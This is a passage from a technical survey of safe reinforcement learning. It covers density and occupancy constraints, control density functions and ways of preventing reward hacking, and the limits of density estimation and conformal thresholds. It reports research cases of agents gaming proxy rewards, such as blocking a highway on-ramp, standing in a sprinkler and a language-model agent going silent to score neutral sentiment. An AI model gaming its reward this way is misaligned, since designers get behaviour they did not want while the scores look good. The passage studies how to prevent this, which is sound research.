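With α = 2, one update raises the penalty on a state with a density of 0.5 and a limit of 0.3 from 0 to 0.4. The penalty keeps rising until the policy visits the state less. If the limit is zero and chance alone sometimes takes the agent there, the penalty rises forever. Estimating density with a Gaussian kernel has the same effect, because the kernel gives some density to forbidden states near a permitted path.

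Qin and colleagues proved that the algorithm gets close to the optimal penalties even if each round of training is imperfect. The proof assumes a strongly convex objective. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, so the proof applies only with an added regularising term. In the example of the slow and fast vehicle, this term makes the policy shift gradually as the penalty changes, instead of jumping as it does under the linear objective.

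The paper's main test sent electric vehicles through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to avoid running low on energy without crowding the stations, but charging for longer makes crowding worse. Over ten trials, all methods met the energy limit, but only the density method kept the stations within capacity, and it also earned the highest reward. The three competing methods used cost limits converted from the density limits, a form that suits them less well.

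On five standard benchmark tasks that originally set limits on costs, the density method generally earned more reward while meeting those limits. The limits apply to the final policy, but Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations early in training, which would be a serious problem on a real vehicle.

### Control density functions

Control theory has a related method for systems that follow a differential equation ẋ = f(x). In 2001 Anders Rantzer published a dual to Lyapunov's theorem. A Lyapunov function must fall along every trajectory, while Rantzer's theorem uses a density ρ that is positive away from the target and satisfies

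∇·(fρ) > 0 almost everywhere.

If fρ also decays fast enough at large distances, almost every starting state leads to the target. The exceptions together have zero volume. One might lie exactly behind a round obstacle, where the routes to the left and right are equally good. *Safe Motion Planning for Quadruped Robots Using Density Functions* (2023) applies this result to walking robots.

The divergence ∇·(fρ) measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. The undiscounted flow equation has the same form, since outflow minus inflow equals the trajectories that start there. For ẋ = −x and ρ = 1/x², the flow fρ is −1/x and its derivative is 1/x², which is positive everywhere except at the target. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) derives Rantzer's inequality from a condition on how densities evolve over time, but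 leaves the converse open.

A control density function adds safety by setting the density to zero on obstacles. Narayanan, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions*, use

ρ(x) = Ψ₁(x) ⋯ Ψ_L(x) / V(x)^α,

where V is the squared distance to the target. Each Ψ is 0 on its obstacle and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of a surrounding "sensing region". A planner then looks ten steps ahead and accepts only actions that satisfy

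ρ(x_{k+1}) − ρ(x_k) + Δt (∇·f) ρ(x_k) ≥ 0.

This density describes a desired flow and is not estimated from data. For the simple wheeled robot in the first test, ∇·f is zero, so the constraint requires that the density never fall. A robot that starts at a positive density therefore cannot move into an obstacle.

The guarantee of reaching the target is weaker. In the planner's constraint, ∇·f is calculated as if the action were the same in neighbouring states, but a controller's action varies with the state. For a robot that heads straight for the target with velocity −x in n dimensions, Rantzer's inequality requires α > n/2, but any positive α satisfies the planner's constraint. Narayanan and colleagues set α to 0.1 for an underwater vehicle. They leave to later work the proof of stability and the proof that the planner can always find an acceptable action.

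They compared the method with a control barrier function in the same planner, on a route past an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre:

| Constraint | Setting | Smallest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Density function | Sensing radius 2 | 0.85 m |
| Density function | Sensing radius 3 | 1.17 m |
| Density function | Sensing radius 4 | 1.47 m |
| Barrier function | Decay rate 0.3 | 0.72 m |
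| Barrier function | Decay rate 0.5 | 0.33 m |
| Barrier function | Decay rate 0.7 | 0.11 m |

No run hit the obstacle, and both planners took about 8 milliseconds per decision. The distance grows by about 0.3 metres with each step in the sensing radius, which supports the claim that a sensing radius is easier to tune. The larger distances don't show that density functions are safer, because the settings are not equivalent.

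In simulation, the underwater vehicle passed 8.3 metres from a sphere with the density function and 2.2 metres from it with the barrier function. These methods require known equations of motion, though *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence* (2024) allows for some uncertainty in the dynamics and the starting state.

### Penalties added after training

Sometimes the unsafe set becomes known only after training, for example when part of a warehouse closes. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, start from a library of trained policies. For each policy π_j they estimate its occupancy of the new hazard and calculate a penalty such as

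risk_j = −log(τ − d^{π_j}(U)).

With τ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.0 at an occupancy of 0.05 and 4.6 at 0.09, and it grows without limit as the occupancy approaches 0.1. In each state, the agent computes Q_j(s,a) − c × risk_j for every policy j and action a, then takes the action with the highest result, without needing to retrain any network.

Each policy has a single penalty that is the same in every state, so it still counts after the agent has passed the hazard. Switching between policies can also be dangerous. If one policy passes north of the hazard and another passes south, changing between them halfway may take the agent straight through it. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that low risk for each policy does not guarantee low risk for the combination, and that an occupancy measure captures exposure to the hazard, not the probability of ever hitting it.

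On a simulated robot arm, the method reduced failures from 85% to 26%. In a navigation task, it reduced the share of episodes that entered the hazard from 50% to 21%. A separate test compared it with PPO trained on the new task for about 40 minutes, with a target of at most 10% of episodes entering the hazard:

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained with a limit | 99.7% | 24.0% |
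| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

PPO missed its target but did better on both measures than TRAM with either of the two smaller weights. With the largest weight, TRAM was safer but failed to reach the goal in nine out of ten episodes. The risk in this test was each policy's measured probability of entering the hazard, so the table provides no evidence about occupancy penalties in particular.

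A designer who can retrain can also use such a penalty during training. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the derivative of a nonlinear function of the occupancy as the reward for each step. For the logarithmic penalty, the derivative with respect to d(U) is 1/(τ − d(U)). With τ = 0.1, the penalty for an unsafe step therefore rises from 20 at an occupancy of 0.05 to 100 at 0.09.

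### What each method has to know

| Method | Dynamics | What people must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Transition probabilities, or estimates of them | Rewards, costs and a limit |
| Density-constrained learning | None, but new runs after every policy update | Rewards and a density limit for each state |
| Control density functions | Equations of motion | The target, the obstacles' shapes and the sensing regions |
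| Penalties after training | Runs of each policy in the new task, or a model of it | Rewards, the unsafe set, a penalty weight and a library of policies |

All four methods need a complete list of hazards, since an omitted hazard has no penalty or limit. The first and last methods still work with only a fixed dataset, but their estimates of how much time a new policy would spend in U depend on how well the data cover U and the paths into it.

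## Can staying close to a trusted policy's occupancy prevent reward hacking?

The methods in the previous section assume that the reward and the list of hazards are correct. In practice the reward is often a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what the designer wants because it is easier to specify or measure. An agent can earn a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wants, which researchers call reward hacking. In one traffic simulator, the proxy for short journeys was the average speed of all cars. An agent controlling some of the cars learned to block a highway on-ramp by stopping on it. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars behind the agent waited indefinitely.

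Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, and that rarity is a sign that average speed may be a poor guide to journey times when a car does. Laidlaw and colleagues built a training method on this observation, penalising a policy when its occupancy moves away from a trusted policy's. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an early version of this work, tested the idea in a gridworld and a driving environment.

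### Correlated proxies

The definition starts from a trusted "base policy", such as one that imitates human drivers. A proxy reward is r-correlated if, over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy, its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero. Outside that occupancy, the two rewards may differ in any way. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

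A learned reward can meet this condition. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.8. But to measure the error, someone has to score a sample of that behaviour with the true reward.

### The cliff road

Language-model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities rather than changes in occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The base policy drives slowly, while the proxy rewards arriving quickly but not staying on the road.

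As an invented example, suppose the base policy swerves off the road with probability 0.01% per step and the new policy with probability 1%. With γ = 0.99, the share of time at the bottom of the cliff rises from 1% to 50%. The KL divergence between the two state distributions is 1.61, but the average divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.018.

Averaging over steps accounts for most of this gap. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average into a total of 1.82 over the run. This total is always at least as large as the divergence between the occupancies, because an occupancy describes only the last state-action pair of a randomly ended run, and ignoring the rest of the run cannot increase KL divergence. A tight limit on the total would therefore protect the car, but it would also penalize harmless changes at every step. A new way of steering that leaves the car's route unchanged would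 count 100 times as much as in the occupancy comparison.

The same problem appears in a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the proxy rewards this. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the trusted policy than the desired policy is when distance is measured by action probabilities, but farther when it is measured by occupancy.

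### Deriving the guarantee

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Under d^base, the base policy's occupancy, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The difference P − rT then has mean 0 and variance

1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

Let G_P and G_T be the new policy's gains in the two rewards over the base policy. Because P − rT averages zero under the base policy,

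G_P − r G_T = Σ (d^π − d^base)(P − rT).

Multiplying and dividing each term by √d^base and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

G_P − r G_T ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²), where χ² = Σ (d^π − d^base)² / d^base.

Rearranging produces the theorem:

G_T ≥ (1/r) [G_P − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, any proxy gain above a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations guarantees a gain in true reward. A proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. For the three-state vehicle with the same r, doubling the chance of drifting off the road gives χ² = 0.17 and a threshold of 0.25. The reckless vehicle that always drives into Crash has χ² = 4.76 and a threshold of 1.31.

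The same inequality applied to P alone shows that the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². A policy passes the test only if its proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum. The threshold is 31% of the maximum for r = 0.95, 60% for r = 0.8 and 87% for r = 0.5, so a weak proxy leaves little room for improvement.

The theorem also requires that the policy never visit a state-action pair that the base policy never visits, because the χ² divergence would be infinite if it did. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed problems in which some policy is better than the base policy on both the proxy and true rewards, but the bound is not positive for any policy. In these problems, the bound prevents reward hacking only by favouring the base policy.

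Penalties on action probabilities have no such guarantee. For a broad family of them, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in some environment a policy can improve on the penalised objective while losing true reward. The proof uses the example from the first section, where an altered policy moves to an absorbing state with probability 2% per step instead of 1%. The proxy reward favours the absorbing state, the true reward favours the other state, and the two rewards agree everywhere else.

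With r = 0.8, the altered policy gains 0.033 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward. The average KL divergence between its action probabilities and the base policy's is only 0.00013, so a KL penalty would need a weight of about 250 to cancel the gain. The altered policy correctly fails the occupancy test because its proxy gain is below the 0.064 that the bound requires.

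### Training with an occupancy penalty

Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ². In each round it collects runs from the current policy and the base policy, and estimates the density ratio d^π/d^base with a classifier of the kind described earlier. The algorithm subtracts

(λ/√χ²) × d^π(s,a)/d^base(s,a)

from the proxy reward of each step and updates the policy with PPO. The version with KL divergence subtracts λ times the logarithm of the ratio. For a pair that the policy visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9, so χ² discourages rare behaviour much more strongly. In practice ORPO caps the subtracted term, because it can otherwise grow large enough to make training fail.

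Each round needs new runs of the current policy. This is acceptable in a simulator, but it rules out learning from a fixed dataset.

### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic and tomato tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues used a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, and the diabetes simulator with a proxy based on the price of insulin. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one standing in for the true reward. The table gives median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

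| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
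| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

Reward hacking occurred in every unpenalised run. Occupancy penalties showed their clearest advantage in glucose control, where the χ² occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, while action penalties did no better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the χ² occupancy penalty achieved only 11% of the available improvement. In traffic, its advantage is small and depends on comparing states and actions together. A χ² penalty on the distribution of states alone scored −2.18, worse than either action penalty.

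These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, chosen by true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The results depend heavily on this weight. In traffic, a quarter of the best weight gave −54, almost as bad as no penalty. In glucose control, five times the best weight gave −113. That is worse than the base policy, even though a stronger penalty should only keep the learned policy closer to it. Errors in the classifier or in training seem a likely cause.

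The theorem's suggested λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. In the four tasks with occupancy penalties, the best χ² weights were at most a fifth of that standard deviation. The formula gives weights that small only if r is about 0.98 or higher. If the real correlations were lower, the best penalties were weaker than the theorem suggests, and its guarantee doesn't explain their results.

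### Why language models are a special case

The last row of the table has no separate occupancy results because a language model that gives a single response makes only one decision, so comparing occupancies is the same as comparing action distributions, as with γ = 0 in the first section. The state is the prompt, and its probability cancels in the ratio of the two policies' occupancies, leaving the ratio of their action probabilities.

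Choosing χ² over KL still made a difference. The χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons against the base model's responses. The KL runs had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one of the five won only 12%, a clear case of reward hacking.

If each token counts as a separate action, the KL divergences are still equal, as long as the action divergence is a discounted sum. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ once training includes conversations and tool use. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the complete transcript, the probabilities of the user's replies and the tools' outputs also cancel, so the KL divergences stay equal. They can differ if the state omits part of the history, such as when it records a database's current contents but not how the agent changed them.

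### Preparing for the worst true reward

ORPO optimises one proxy with a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy whose worst case is best. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain is

r G_P − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_P²).

For r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 now guarantees 0.14 instead of 0.125, and the largest possible gain, 0.5, guarantees 0.40 instead of 0.25. But the threshold is still 0.3. Plotted against the proxy gain, the older bound is a straight line that touches the new curve exactly where both are zero, so the two bounds certify the same policies as improvements. (Leaving out G_P² under the root gives a simpler bound that is also valid but weaker, with a threshold of 0.375.)

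Liu and colleagues also criticise how ORPO estimates the density ratio. The classifier gets only a few updates per round, so it underestimates how unusual some behaviour is. In the traffic environment, the ORPO policy spent 0.04% of its time in state-action pairs that the base policy apparently never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the classifier for longer halved this share, and the new method reduced it to zero.

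The table compares the methods in standard deviations above the base policy's average. The worst-case columns leave out runs that reached unvisited pairs.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO with longer classifier training | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
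| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

The max–min policies have far better worst cases in the first four tasks, as expected, because their training optimises the worst case and ORPO's does not. Their actual true reward is lower than ORPO's on three of the five tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO fell below the base policy, which counts as reward hacking by the definition above, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement there.

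The base policy would score zero in every column, so in its worst case, each trained policy does worse than the base policy. The max–min training therefore evidently did not find the maximum of its objective.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Under that assumption, its worst-case results were positive, at 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. They became slightly negative when the true reward could include features missing from the proxy. The proxies in these two tasks failed because they lacked such features.

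Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that penalties tied to a trusted policy can also hold back legitimate improvement. Their method doesn't need a trusted policy. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other under the agent's current estimate of return. On seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data free of hacking, and the main experiments used the true dynamics to score the copies.

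### When the base policy is an imitation

A base policy is often a model trained to imitate people. The base policy imitated a driving model in the traffic task, an insulin controller in the glucose task and a mix of lockdown strategies in the pandemic task. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator may not keep an agent close to the people it imitates.

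Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not a distance. Suppose a driver never swerves off the road and an imitator does so 0.1% of the time. The driver's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the driver.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs copy the demonstrator until a certain event happens for the first time, and then pursue reward. Past data can't rule them out, because the event has never happened.

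If the switch adds 30 bits to a program's length, the altered program has at least 2^-30 times the original's weight. An agent that makes the same switch then diverges from the imitator by at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), over its lifetime. This holds even if the demonstrator would never act that way. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

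The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and the conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward leads to bad outcomes, the agent can achieve it, and the KL limit is loose enough to allow the switch.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher and received a reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. Over a 256-token episode, the agent could diverge from the base policy by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

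With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, which is half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and continuing the pattern added almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

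Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer episodes with the same total divergence budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total divergence. The experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

Using χ² would help here, but comparing occupancies instead of actions would not, because the two KL divergences are equal for text. If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model, always choosing it gives a KL divergence of only 10 nats but a χ² of about 22,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 89 standard deviations to pass the test.

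However, the correlation r must then account for all of the imitator's behaviour, including its rare mistakes. A sample of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of containing none of these mistakes. If the mistakes were catastrophic, the correlation estimated from such a sample could be high even though the true correlation is low.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it. If one such hypothesis rules out swerving, the imitator gives swerving zero probability. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the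 probability that the agent asks a person for help. It asks less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

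## How far can density estimates be trusted in high-dimensional control?

Every density score relies on an estimate, and density estimates get worse quickly as the number of variables grows. The simulated hopper that Kang and colleagues used has 15 state and action variables. The navigation tasks used to test SAS have 62 to 90, and a small 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288.

### How many samples does a density need?

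A kernel estimate has two sources of error. Wide bumps blur the density, which shifts the estimate by about h² if the density is smooth (roughly, if its second derivatives are bounded). Narrow bumps contain few samples. In d dimensions a bump of width h covers a volume of about h^d, so with n samples the variance is about 1/(n h^d). Up to constants, the expected squared error is

h⁴ + 1/(n h^d).

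It is smallest when h is about n^(−1/(4+d)), and it then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)).

No other method can do better in general. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* give the minimax result that, for any estimator, some smooth density makes the error at least a constant times n^(−4/(4+d)). *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* proved the same kind of limit for regression, which estimates a function from noisy measurements. Learned dynamics models and value functions therefore face the same problem if we can assume only that they are smooth.

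Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation contains the best-known illustration. The true density is a standard normal distribution, and the goal is to estimate its height at the peak with a relative squared error below 0.1, using the best Gaussian kernel. This takes 19 samples in two dimensions and about 842,000 in ten. The same calculation extends to the control tasks:

| Variables | Example | Samples needed | Extra data to halve the squared error |
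|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 19 | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | – | 842,000 | 11 times |
| 15 | Hopper | 2.8 billion | 27 times |
| 62 | Smallest Safety Gymnasium tasks | over 10^52 | 93,000 times |
| 90 | Largest Safety Gymnasium tasks | over 10^82 | 12 million times |

The hopper dataset had 8.5 million transitions, about a 300th of the figure in the table. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) illustrates the problem using points spread evenly over a cube, where the volume of a ball around any point shrinks sharply as dimensions are added. In 15 dimensions, even the largest ball that fits inside the cube contains only about one point in 86,000, so an estimator that averages over neighbours has almost none to use.

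These figures are too pessimistic for a safety score, which mainly has to rank state-action pairs. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that considerably fewer samples are needed when error is measured in absolute rather than squared terms. The Carnegie Mellon notes recommend settling for an estimate that finds the regions with most of the probability. One way is to keep the bandwidth fixed and estimate the smoothed density, for which the error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

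In the 15-dimensional example, a bandwidth of 0.5 lowers the peak to 19% of its true height. But the blurred density is still a normal distribution with the same centre, so it ranks all points correctly. It also needs only 21,000 samples to reach the accuracy that took 2.8 billion before.

That figure is for the peak, but a safety threshold usually lies far from it. The same relative accuracy takes 4.4 million samples at a typical distance from the centre, and 900 million at a distance that only about 1% of samples exceed. The dimension also still affects the sample size through the constants. With 90 variables and the same bandwidth, estimating the density even at the peak takes about 10^21 samples.

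### When the data have fewer dimensions than the variables

A walking robot's joints move together, so its recorded joint angles and speeds may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full state space. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) shows that the rate at which the error falls with more data then depends on the dimension of the surface. In its experiment, data with only three non-zero coordinates were placed in spaces of 5, 10 and 50 dimensions, and the error fell at the same rate in all three as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 points. Halving the squared error takes 3.4 times as much data with three intrinsic dimensions and 27 times as much with 15.

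A problem can be harder in a higher-dimensional space even when the rate is the same. There are 10 ways to choose three coordinates out of five, but 19,600 ways to choose three out of 50. If each sample picks its three coordinates at random, 10,000 samples provide about 1,000 for each choice in the five-dimensional space, but about one for every two choices in the 50-dimensional space.

Low-dimensional data may also have no density in the full space. If all samples lie exactly on a circle in the plane, the density is infinite on the circle and zero elsewhere. Cross-validation, which chooses a bandwidth by testing predictions on omitted samples, then selects a bandwidth of zero. Something similar happens in control data when a state includes both the sine and cosine of a joint angle, or when the recorded controller is deterministic.

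With a little noise, the circle becomes a thin layer. Suppose recorded actions differ from the controller's rule with a standard deviation of about 0.001. An action that differs by 0.01 is ten standard deviations out, which raises its energy by 50. Even if the action is harmless, this penalty will outweigh any difference in energy between common and rare states along the layer.

Estimators can also make up for missing samples with assumptions. The crudest is that all variables are independent, which replaces one d-dimensional problem with d one-dimensional ones. But if a car's data contain many speeds of 100 km/h and many distances of 10 metres to a wall, a model that treats speed and distance as independent will assign the combination a fairly high density, even if the two rarely occur together. A forest, which models selected pairs of variables jointly, can avoid this error if it links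 speed and distance. Neural networks make weaker assumptions that are harder to state, so it is also harder to tell when those assumptions fail.

### Correlated samples

The rates above assume independent samples, but successive steps of a trajectory are nearly the same. Suppose a region contains 500 recorded pairs and each run that enters it stays for 50 steps. The data then contain only ten separate visits, so the estimated density has a relative standard error of about 32%, compared with 4.5% for 500 independent samples. A transition count such as 8.5 million can therefore greatly overstate how much is known about rare regions.

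Correlation between steps can also lead cross-validation to choose too narrow a bandwidth. If it omits one step at a time, the steps just before and after stay in the training data, so a very narrow kernel appears to predict the omitted step well. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, exact duplicates in the data drive the chosen bandwidth to zero. Omitting whole trajectories avoids most of this problem.

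### The likeliest input may never occur

More data and better estimators would remove the errors described so far. Other problems remain even if the density is known perfectly.

Suppose that a robot has 90 independent sensor readings, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the energy of a reading x is

E(x) = (x₁² + … + x₉₀²)/2.

The squares of an ordinary reading's 90 values add up to about 90, so its energy is about 45 nats higher than that of an input with all 90 values at zero. The all-zero input therefore has a density some 10^19 times higher than an ordinary reading, but nothing like it will ever appear in normal operation. There is so little volume near the centre that almost all readings lie about 9.5 units from it, in what information theorists call the typical set, and fewer than one in ten billion come within five units.

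A fault that replaced every reading with its long-run average would therefore get the best possible safety score. A planner that searches for the lowest energy also tends to move towards this centre, which may partly explain why more imagined rollouts did not improve SAS.

One remedy is to flag energies that are unusually low as well as those that are unusually high. Normal readings have energies with a standard deviation of 6.7, so the all-zero input is nearly seven standard deviations below the average, and a two-sided test would catch it. However, some abnormal inputs have normal energies. An input with one reading at 9.5 and the other 89 at zero has almost exactly the average energy, so it would pass, although a single sensor 9.5 standard deviations from its mean almost certainly indicates a fault.

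### Density depends on the coordinates

Earlier, changing the units of speed shifted every energy by the same amount and left the ranking alone. A nonlinear change of variables can alter the ranking too. Let x have the density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, so that values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. Now record y = x³ instead. The density of y is the density of x divided by the derivative 3x²:

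2x / 3x² = 2/(3x).

This falls as x rises, so the ranking is reversed:

| Value of x | Density of x | Density of y = x³ | Ratio to a uniform reference on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

If we recorded x² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere and no value would look rare. All three versions contain the same information, and a robot's designer may have no particular reason to choose one over another. For example, a state could contain speed or kinetic energy, or a distance or its logarithm.

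Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use such changes of variables to argue that density carries less information about anomalies than its users assume, even without estimation error or high dimension. Detecting anomalies by density requires strong assumptions, which they ask researchers to state explicitly. For a controller, the assumption would be roughly that equal volumes of the chosen state-action space matter equally. This is hard to defend when the states are compressed codes that a neural network makes from camera images, because the network's training determines the coordinates, and a second training run could produce different coordinates and therefore a different ranking by density.

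The last column of the table shows that a ratio of densities avoids this dependence on coordinates. If a reference distribution goes through the same change of variables, its density is divided by the same derivative, which cancels in the ratio. The density ratios that earlier sections used to compare a policy with a dataset or a trusted policy are therefore unaffected by the choice of coordinates. The probabilities of whole regions are also unaffected, as long as the region's boundary is translated along with the data. But someone still has to choose the reference. A distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x³, so using "uniform noise" as the reference makes the ratio depend on the coordinates again.

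### What image models revealed

These problems became widely known through image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to images of the kind they were trained on.

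Part of their explanation was that the house numbers have similar average pixel values but vary less. Likewise, if an unfamiliar environment gives the 90 sensors readings with the same mean but half the standard deviation, their average energy is about 11 instead of 45, so nearly every unfamiliar reading looks safer than the normal ones.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson gave another explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). The flows they studied had mostly learned how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in all photographs, and little about what the pictures show. Flows trained on features from an image-recognition network did better. This supports the practice in robotics of scoring compressed features instead of pixels, but the score can then detect only changes that the features preserve.

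Researchers have proposed several corrections. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested the two-sided test described above, which works best on batches of inputs. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on corrupted inputs so that it learns mainly the background. Serrà and colleagues (2019) corrected for an image's simplicity, measured by how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, because simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show. The last two corrections amount to choosing a reference distribution.

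### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Whatever the score, a controller needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from N runs that were not used to train the score. It gives each run a single number, such as its highest score, and for a target false-alarm rate α it takes the

⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest

of these numbers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and α = 0.05, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 numbers. The proof is short. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1 in 20. With only 18 calibration runs, no finite threshold would give this guarantee.

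The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds for any score, even random numbers, but random numbers would detect only about 5% of failures.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. About one set of 19 runs in seven gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%, compared with fewer than 1% of sets of 199 runs. Testing the rate also takes many runs. The surgical study used 20 further successful runs per task, and even if none had set off an alarm, a true rate of up to 14% would have been plausible.

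Steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate their latent safety filter based on disagreement between models in two stages. For each calibration trajectory, they find the score that only a small share of its steps exceed. They then apply the conformal rule to these scores to set the threshold. With the allowed shares of steps and trajectories both set to 5%, the method guarantees that at least 95% of new trajectories have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold.

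The guarantee allows five steps in a 100-step trajectory to exceed the threshold, so a system that sounded an alarm at the first high score could do so in every normal run. It also covers only trajectories like those in the calibration data, and the filter's own interventions produce different ones. Seo and colleagues say their assurance applies to one component, the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and not to the safety of the whole system.

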